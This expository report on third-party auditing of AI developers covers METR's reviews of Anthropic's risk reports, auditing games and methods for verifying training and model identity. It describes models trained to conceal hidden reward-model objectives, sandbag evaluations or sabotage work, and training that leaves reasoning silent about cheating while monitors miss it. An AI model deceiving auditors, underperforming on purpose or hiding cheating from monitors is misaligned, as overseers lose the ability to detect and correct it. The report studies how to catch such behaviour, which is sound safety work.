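Developers have been most willing to give auditors internal documents and time with staff. The clearest example is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low.

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, a draft of its internal review, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. Both the report and METR's review changed several times as a result.

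For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and assessed the decisions to withhold them. This outside check is useful because readers of a public report can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassment, while METR could read the withheld text. METR (2026) recorded in a companion review of an earlier version that Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

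The most critical of the series came in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

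Verifying a claim is different from evaluating a system. The company's claim was probably true, but the company had not shown that it was. A processor maker's statement that an update "changes nothing else" could easily be probably true but unproven too, but the public has no equivalent review of such a statement.

An outside auditor's request for records can lead a company to find an incident it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents in its partner's tests. In August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, staff came across a set the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It found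 no other case as serious.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and monitor settings, and to about a dozen staff for interviews. Rein and Kaufman then gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. A METR employee had previously spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, which METR announced in March.

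Three weeks is short compared with the nine months Google spent on TDX. The six people now at Anthropic could make up some of the difference if they stay, because they won't have to relearn the company's systems each time, but they may also become friendly with the people they are assessing. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. METR has other funding, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but the team depends on Anthropic for desks, computers and permission to be there.

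### METR's October review of the risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend; automated research; and help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment was low because its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", known misalignment was unlikely to do much harm, and unnoticed misalignment that was both severe and pervasive was very unlikely. It also argues that if a model did try something catastrophic, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most forms of it.

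Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new terms for evaluators, so they did not have the access that the six embedded employees got.

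The outside auditors' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with any confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

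This support is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the models' limits. Models get more capable every few months, and the argument weakens at the same rate. An argument based on good monitoring or good training would have lasted longer.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Redactions are supposed to protect secrets without changing the overall picture, but these changed it in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic may have had a sound reason for them, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Without METR's review, though, the public would have overestimated the monitoring and been unable to discover the error.

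The reviewers could not test some of the report's claims, including that the processes used to train the models were somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. They would have needed the training configuration to test that one. With only the report, they could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning made sense, but they had to accept its description of what it had done.

Anthropic had the right to redact or block METR's review. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect METR's conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favor, as the review was not flattering. But a developer's right to block reviews makes the published record as a whole harder to interpret, because the public sees only the reviews the developer allowed and would not normally learn that others had been blocked.

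### More access, more redactions

The terms announced in October removed the veto. METR's team can publish its conclusions even if Anthropic objects, according to the French trade press article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still require redactions.

In November, METR published two documents on how far AI was automating AI research at Anthropic. For these, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

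According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted evidence was hard even to describe without revealing its contents.

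| METR's work | What METR saw | Developer's power over publication | How developers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, February to March 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, non-public evidence | Could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed | Removed nothing important, except where METR noted it |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or block the review | Made no redactions |
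| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the most informative evidence |

According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR also wrote a private report for each company in the pilot, and no company had editorial control over the public report.

The heaviest redactions came with the deepest access, partly because an auditor who has seen few secrets has few to remove. The subject also matters. Evidence on how much AI speeds up a company's research is close to a description of how to speed up research, so a rival would want the same parts that METR found most useful. Evidence that a monitor misses certain kinds of misbehavior is less valuable to a competitor. The November case therefore doesn't show that deep access always leads to heavy redactions.

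Still, the redactions keep other outside experts from examining evidence that they might well read differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the October announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

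Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Cotra says this would let other companies copy the safety methods that work, let scientists outside the industry join the debate, and let everyone judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. Even in the Hugging Face investigation, which Cotra considers a fairly good example, METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

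Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right approach for now. Cotra thinks AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague to verify or refute, and that producing evidence is more urgent. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on verification.

Cotra is probably right about broad statements such as "catastrophic risk is low". METR's reviews of those statements read more like expert opinions than audits, and they could hardly have been anything else. But developers also make narrow statements, such as that no grader saw a model's reasoning during training. An auditor with the records can check these and publish a clear answer without revealing much about how the company trains its models. Oddly, much of the deepest access has gone to checking the broad statements, which are the hardest to settle in public.

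### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Their private questions can leak into training data, and a developer that knows how they score answers can train its model to score well.

Bucknall and colleagues define the privacy problem using four sets. P_M is what the developer wants to keep private, and R_M is what it may require from the evaluator. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_E is what it may require from the developer. There is a privacy problem if the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty). The problem is mutual if the developer also needs something the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either).

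Besides the weights, developers of closed models keep secret the architecture, the training methods and data, and details that would help people get around the safeguards. A developer may also have less respectable reasons for secrecy, such as hiding training data because it contains private information or because publishing it would invite a copyright suit.

Evaluators need several of these things to interpret their own results. GPT-4 impressed people by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. Bucknall and colleagues note that the internet has many TikZ drawings of animals, and that without access to the training data nobody can tell how much of the unicorn came from examples the model was trained on.

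Outside evaluators have themselves already limited what they test. When OpenAI's o3 model took the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, the organizers used a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set.

The two demands conflict when a developer lends out a model without safeguards. The developer has reason to monitor what the evaluator does with it, which seems reasonable after AISI's test of Mythos 5, but monitoring also reveals the test. Anthropic examined the transcripts of all nine runs that went wrong for its assessment of that incident, so by then it knew a good deal about how AISI sets up such an exercise.

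Working on the developer's premises protects the developer but leaves the evaluator more exposed. The six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, so Anthropic could in principle log everything they type. This matters little when they read documents or interview staff, but it is a serious problem if they want to run a private test, because the logs would reveal their questions. The arrangement with the deepest access is therefore poorly suited to private testing, the oldest kind of evaluation, and a careful evaluator might read documents on site but run its best tests elsewhere.

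Evaluators that hold confidential material on their own systems must keep it secure. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but developers are likely to consider the incident when deciding whether to let an evaluator hold such material.

Evaluators can reduce their exposure by retiring questions once a developer might have seen them, but good questions are expensive to write, and new ones make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. Evaluators can also ask the developer to promise not to keep logs, but they then have to trust that promise because they can't inspect the developer's system.

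## What auditors find with deeper access

Deeper access has costs for both developers and auditors, so it is only worthwhile if auditors who see more also find more.

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than a model's answers to their questions to audit it rigorously. Auditors with access to the model's internals could attack it more effectively, study what happens inside it and retrain it. If they also had the developer's records, they could examine how the developer built the model and choose better tests.

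Exercises testing this argument came later. In a typical exercise, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can also see what the auditors missed, which isn't possible in an audit of a commercial model.

### A hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing exercise. The model's hidden objective was to earn high scores from reward models, the AI graders used in training, by exploiting the graders' errors. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5, the model first learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all such graders supposedly share. Further training taught the model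 to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the model puts chocolate into every recipe and asks for tips. These habits are easy to notice, but the motive behind them is hard to find.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective and three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. This fits Casper and colleagues' argument well. But four teams are a small sample, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result can't show which of them mattered.

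AI auditors have since replayed the game many times, which helps to separate the two. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single AI agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. A tool for reading the model's internal activity and a tool for searching its training data were both key. However, the first tool worked only if its makers had built it using the same data as the model, including the invented documents, so it may have been little more than an indirect way of searching that data.

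In their May 2026 replay, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave different agents different tools. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. Agents with no training data could still succeed if they had the translator that turns internal activity into words, but they did so in only about 12 to 15% of runs. The translator's output sometimes includes made-up details, and a version trained on a later layer of the model produced no mention of reward models.

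So the training data was the easy route to this objective, and internal activity was a slower one that sometimes worked without it.

### Models that hid their abilities

The UK's AISI tested for a different kind of flaw, sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were sandbagging. The organizers could prove this because both did much better when their input contained a secret trigger.

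An auditing team of three or four people had the weights of all five models from the start. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. For another 80 person-hours, they could also retrain the models on up to 16 correct worked answers. The last two columns show how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

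| Model | What it really did | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing wrong | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing wrong | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing wrong | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

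Both sandbagging models had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. The organizers had also given some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The probes pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to the double negatives. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, although their predictions would have been somewhat better if they had.

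Retraining worked much better. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. But this sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a better score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time before they could try retraining on Oak's hacking tasks, where later analysis suggested they would probably have caught the sandbagging.

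Some audits, such as those measuring how much a model could help a hacker, only need the model to perform at full strength. Retraining can achieve that without settling whether the model was sandbagging before. But the secret triggers may have made the hidden abilities easier to restore than those of a model that held back for its own reasons. Only one team did the auditing, so the exercise can't show how often auditors in general would succeed.

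*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that another method based on retraining worked on all seven models with planted behaviors in its main comparison. The researchers started with 13 models but dropped six because the planted behavior didn't show up clearly enough when they tested for it. This made the test cleaner, but an auditor can't investigate only the models whose flaws are easy to trigger.

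### When questions were enough

Auditors sometimes need only the model's outputs. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, correctly classified all five within two hours.

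The automated agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman found evidence of the other two in the outputs by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behavior.

AuditBench is a much larger test with models that do hide their flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, such as constant flattery or a bias toward Russia's geopolitical interests, across 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the investigator could only use ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts.

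The three most useful tools worked only with text. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and used them in unusual ways, for instance by having the target continue raw text instead of answering a question. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The tools that read or altered internal activity all did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four points on models trained more strongly against confessing. One of these tools, meant to make models more honest, led models to admit to faults they didn't have and sent the investigator after false leads.

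This is evidence against the idea that auditors always do better by looking inside the model. AuditBench didn't test access to training data or retraining, so it doesn't show whether they help. Its text-only tools allow more than a customer can do in a chat window, so an auditor of a closed model might have to ask the developer for them.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AuditBench* pointed out that the results cover only today's best internal tools, not future ones. The investigator was also a small model that used some tools badly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a newer version of the translator that is more accurate on tests based on auditing tasks and makes fewer false claims. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) found no clear gain for AI auditors from current tools of this kind.

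Questioning a model also has a practical advantage. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that it works regardless of how the model is built. An auditor can therefore put the same questions to the model's successor, while a tool that reads internal activity may have to be rebuilt.

### When questions failed

Questioning a model fails when a flaw rarely shows and the auditor doesn't know where to look. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favor one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Five ways of questioning the models detected this in 0% of attempts, even when the auditors knew which circumstances triggered it. When the auditors knew the politician but not the circumstances, the highest detection rate for any model was 17%.

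It was easier to detect in the training data. An AI reviewer rated random samples of 100 training conversations and picked out planted ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data. At that level, though, a larger share of the conversations it flagged were harmless.

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) also found that auditors of language models needed some hints about the planted behavior. Nobody can give hints in an audit of a real model, but training data can serve the same purpose. For example, an auditor who finds a strange set of documents about one politician knows to ask the model about that politician. This supports Casper and colleagues' claim that records help auditors aim their tests.

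### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these results might mislead if planted flaws differ from those that commercial models pick up by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which could make planted flaws too easy to find.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found the opposite problem, that careless training can damage a model's general abilities and make its flaw harder to find. Models in one published set had learned to answer only yes or no, and one gave no reasons when the researchers asked for them. In another set of 19 models, a simple tool for reading internal activity recovered the planted habit better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Both questions and internal tools may therefore work better on an undamaged commercial model than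 these exercises suggest.

A few studies have looked at natural behavior rather than planted flaws. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviors that nobody had planted in the models, such as a particular coding mistake, and measured whether specific changes to the prompt would change them. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the results from the transcript alone or with the help of one of three tools for reading internal activity. All three tools had helped in earlier exercises with planted flaws, but none improved its predictions here.

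Most of these behaviors had simple causes that were already visible in the transcript. A model that writes code to fool a grader might be a better subject for internal tools. But Karvonen and colleagues advise treating the tools' evidence about causes as only suggestive.

In one real audit, researchers investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The translator that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the model's internal activity suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An outside auditor with access to the internal activity but not the training data could have made a good guess at the cause but could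 not have checked it.

### Which access is worth most

How much deeper access helps depends partly on the claim being audited. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training detectors for three auditing tasks and varying the detectors' access, data and computing power. The first task was to estimate how differently small models treated two groups of people. More queries and larger detectors helped much more than deeper access, since this kind of unfairness is a property of the outputs.

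In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, no matter how many queries it could make. Seeing the model's internal activity helped because that activity is harder to fake than a single answer.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal activity. With the activity of one layer as well, it scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. More layers added little, so a developer might be able to give auditors most of the benefit without showing them the whole model. But even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were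 not in the training data, so an auditor looking for an unknown flaw can't expect a score of 0.99.

An auditor who can get only one thing beyond good query access should usually ask for the training data, with a way to search it. It quickly exposed the hidden objective, revealed the narrow loyalty that questions missed, and explained why Claude answered in Russian. These exercises favor it, though, because whoever plants a flaw usually puts it in the data. A natural flaw might instead come from how a grader scored the model, and then the auditor would also need the grader's instructions and inputs. A commercial model's training data is also enormous, and in the replayed game, the agents with more data to search did worse.

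For checking claims about a model's greatest abilities, permission to retrain the model is probably more useful than access to its training data. Reading the model's internal activity also helps, particularly when the auditor has no training data or suspects that the model's answers are dishonest, but it has so far been the least reliable of the three. The weights matter mainly because they let auditors retrain the model and read its internal activity.

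Casper and colleagues were therefore right that an auditor who only asks a model questions can miss serious flaws. But the most helpful access was often to training data, which they classed as "outside-the-box" rather than white-box.

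## Checking how a model was trained and which model is running

An auditor who wants to know how a developer trained a model needs the developer's records, because the weights don't contain them. The auditor's findings help customers only if the model they are using is the one the records describe. Checking which model is running is a separate problem, and the tools for it are more developed.

### Why weights don't reveal their own history

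Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. The finished weights equal the starting values plus the sum of those steps. Many different series of steps add up to the same sum, just as many different sets of deposits and withdrawals lead to the same bank balance.

Reinforcement learning also loses information at every step. In its simplest form, the training code responds to each attempt like this:

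change in weights = step size × (score − average score) × direction

The direction is the change to the weights that would make the model more likely to repeat the whole attempt, and the score is a single number. So the weights move in exactly the same way whether a grader takes off a point because the reasoning admits to cheating or because the answer is clumsy.

The formula also suggests why penalizing a model's answer can affect its reasoning. The direction covers everything the model wrote, so a low score makes both the answer and the reasoning less likely. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports this effect in toy training tasks, where a model penalized for mentioning a form of cheating in its output also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes another cause of reasoning that omits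 cheating. When the researchers added a term that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier version, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt.

An auditor who catches a model cheating without mentioning it in its written reasoning can't conclude that a grader penalized that reasoning. To check the claim that the model's written reasoning was not penalized in training, the auditor would need several kinds of record, since each has gaps that another might fill.

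| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model learned from examples of sanitized reasoning, including an older model's | Anything that scoring caused |
| Reward and penalty rules | What the developer told graders to judge | What the graders actually received |
| Training code | How the program put together each grader's input | Changes during the run, unless the developer kept every version |
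| Logs | Exact inputs and scores for particular episodes | Rare faults, and stages that nobody logged |
| Computing records | Whether the listed stages account for all the machine time | Stages too small to stand out |

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see training processes and how computing power is allocated. Computing records are useful because they come from a different source than the training team's list of stages. If the listed stages account for only 95% of the machine time, the auditor can ask about the other 5%.

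But small training stages can matter. Redwood Research guessed that the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens (fragments of text), and that OpenAI's grading mistake might have changed the scores on up to 1.5 billion of them. That is 0.015% of the run, which is far too little to notice in the accounts, but it is possibly more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on the problem.

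### What an outsider could have seen in the Argon case

Google's October 2026 figures show how misleading a model can look without these records. In the small training run that Google analyzed for its Gemini 4 Argon safety report, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

The percentages that Cheng quotes from the report are easier to understand as counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts applies to their number, so that it took 126 in the same number of attempts at the end. The share of silent shortcuts, which the reasoning didn't mention, went from 11.2% to 36.4%. Their number therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell much more, by 61%, so the model probably also used fewer or milder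 words for the shortcuts it still mentioned.

An outsider who searched the reasoning for such words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter.

Many shortcuts are visible in the finished work, for example in code that passes a test without solving the problem. A careful tester who could see only that work could have estimated how often the model cheated, but could not have known whether its reasoning contained an admission of cheating.

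An auditor with both the work and the raw reasoning could have measured the silent share of shortcuts. But a figure of 36.4% means little without a comparison, and customers get only the finished model. If Google had also supplied the version from the start of training, the auditor would have needed only about 40 shortcuts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Auditors have good reason to ask for earlier versions, since they could learn something this important with so little work.

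Access to the model's internal activity might have exposed silent cases directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it. An auditor could use such a probe to detect that a model is cheating now, but not to identify which part of its training taught it to stay quiet.

The comparison run that helped Google find the cause required the training configuration and a good deal of computing power. After its own mistake, OpenAI ran a similar comparison for GPT-5.4 Instant but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

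In practice, outsiders could not have done any of this testing, because the run was not part of any production model. The public knows about it only because Google chose to describe it. The figures measure what such a penalty can do, but an auditor would still need Gemini 4 Argon's own records to find out whether one was applied, and so whether the claim is true of that model.

### Statements, documents, samples and proofs

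Developers' statements are the most readily available evidence in 2026, and they have become more detailed. OpenAI found its grading mistake with an automated system that scanned its past training runs, then published an analysis. Redwood Research's reviewer could not at first evaluate some key claims in the analysis, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions.

The reviewer decided that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised, but this depended on trusting OpenAI not to select its evidence. Assuming the company reported only what helped its case, the reviewer found the post "absolutely not convincing". An auditor's job is to reduce that dependence on trust, which a longer statement from the same company can do only to a limited extent.

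Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) must keep and give the authorities on request. It covers the design of the training process, the main choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize for, where the data came from and how the provider filtered it, and the computing power and time used. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, provides a standard form for this documentation. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, so this evidence already has a legal basis, unlike the other kinds discussed here.

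Still, a developer could fill in the form accurately and leave out everything the second example claim depends on, because the form requires a general description of training, not each grader's input. A developer that intended graders to see only final answers would describe that design in good faith, and the form would not mention a programming error that showed them the reasoning. The entries on computing power could help an auditor who is allowed to see them look for missing stages, but Annex XI gives outside auditors no right to the documentation.

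Sampled logs are much better evidence for this claim, and they need no new technology. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that noticing Anthropic's mistake should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch such faults in advance would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

The auditor should read a few episodes of each kind of task. The post guesses that faults like this arise when many groups build training tasks in parallel and nobody is responsible for checking them all. If so, the fault is usually in the code for particular tasks. With 1,000 kinds of task, for example, reading three episodes of each takes 3,000 readings and catches every kind whose code always exposes the reasoning, however few episodes it contributed. Random sampling would need about 30,000 readings to have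 a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.01% of episodes. The post also suggests checking the end of training more closely, because a small number of episodes there may have a large effect.

Sampling the training logs only works if the list of tasks is complete and nobody has edited the logs. A developer could make edits detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of each day's logs during training. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but logs edited later would no longer match it. All of this could be done now if developers invited auditors to do it, but no outside auditor has published the results of sampling a frontier developer's training logs.

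Cryptographic proof of training would go further, by showing that a particular set of weights came from particular data and code. In an early approach from 2021, called proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. A checker then repeats the training for some of those intervals to see if the results match. They never match exactly, because different chips round their arithmetic differently, so the checker must allow a margin of error. Other researchers then showed how to forge records that fall within that margin.

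A zero-knowledge proof avoids the repetition. The developer produces a short mathematical proof that it followed the agreed training program, and the checker learns nothing else about the data or the weights. If the proof covers training from the random starting values to the finished model, it also rules out an unlisted stage, which none of the other evidence can do. Someone would still have to read the program to see whether it penalizes reasoning, because the proof shows only that the developer followed it.

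Proving how a model was trained takes too much computing time to be practical for large models. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with ten million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step for a model with a trillion weights would take almost three years, and training takes many thousands of steps. Better proof systems and more hardware will reduce this time, but it has to fall enormously. Brundage and colleagues call for funding to make their two highest levels of assurance technically feasible. Proof of training is one of the techniques that might eventually help, but for a model in use in 2026, an auditor should ask for logs.

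### Is it still the same model?

A S.A.F.E. report on firmware can list the hash of the exact file that the reviewers examined, and a device's owner can compare it with the hash of the file on the machine. A remote model's customer can't make this comparison because they receive only the model's text output, which varies even when the model hasn't changed.

Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests of the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one for catching a provider that answers some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The tester needs a copy of the advertised model's weights and uses them to calculate how surprising each token of a response would be. The test adds up the surprise beyond what that model would produce on average, and divides by the expected spread:

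z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the advertised model wrote the response, z should rarely be above 3, about once in 740 responses under a normal distribution. But honest providers use different settings, so the test first adjusts for how random the whole batch of responses is. It then counts the responses that still look wrong and compares the count with a limit based on many legitimate settings.

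The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services offering two open-weight models. The researchers also simulated providers that secretly swapped in another model for 10% of requests. In 13 of 16 setups, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap with 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents. Two older tests, calibrated the same way, detected none of the swaps the researchers used for comparison.

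But one substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, went undetected when it replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, under ordinary user settings. When the older model came from its developer's own platform, the test never caught a 10% swap, even with 400 requests. Replacing a new version with an old one is probably the easiest swap for a developer to make.

Outsiders can't use *API-TAIL* on a closed model because they don't have its weights. An auditor working on the developer's premises could use it by sending questions from ordinary customer accounts and scoring the answers with the weights under audit, without taking away a copy of the weights.

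Another method doesn't need the weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, which are resellers that pass customers' requests on to a developer's model. The tester stores a "fingerprint" of the genuine model's answers to five prompts and later compares it with 50 new answers to each prompt. The researchers tried this on 16 models, including some from the Claude family, and on all 240 ways of substituting one for another. The test clearly separated genuine models from substitutes. Even in the hardest case, the average p-value was about 0.005, which would be unusual for a genuine model.

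These were complete substitutions, which are easier to catch than a swap of one request in ten. Also, a fingerprint taken from the developer's public service can show only that a relay matches that service. To check that the service runs the audited model, the auditor would have to fingerprint the audited weights and repeat the comparison after release. The prompts would have to stay secret, because a dishonest developer that recognized them could send only those requests to the audited model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that checks based only on outputs are often not robust against realistic substitution, and that many stronger checks need access that hosted services don't provide.

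### Small changes after an audit

Providers may quietly adjust a model more often than they replace it with a different one. The cheapest way to detect an adjustment is to track the model's output probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a service the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and compares the average probabilities over time. In laboratory tests, this could detect a single step of extra training. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an older method based on text.

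One study monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The method only works where a provider returns probabilities, and just 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them. The result therefore isn't good evidence that closed models are more stable.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without probabilities. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, then ask for the least random output. Suppose the model gives the two tokens internal scores a and b, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The chance of the first token is

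p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

When a model chooses between two tokens with equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. Suppose a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance rises to only 50.25%, and a tester would need over 300,000 answers to have a good chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.001, its chance rises to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough. The researchers applied this method to 131 services. On most of the commercial services they tested, they found suitable prompts in fewer than 1,500 requests. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only test.

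An alarm from either method does not identify the cause. New graphics processors or different software can shift a model's outputs slightly even if the weights have not changed. The auditor learns that the old findings may no longer apply and has to ask the developer what happened. The alarm is still useful because a test costing cents a year could trigger a review.

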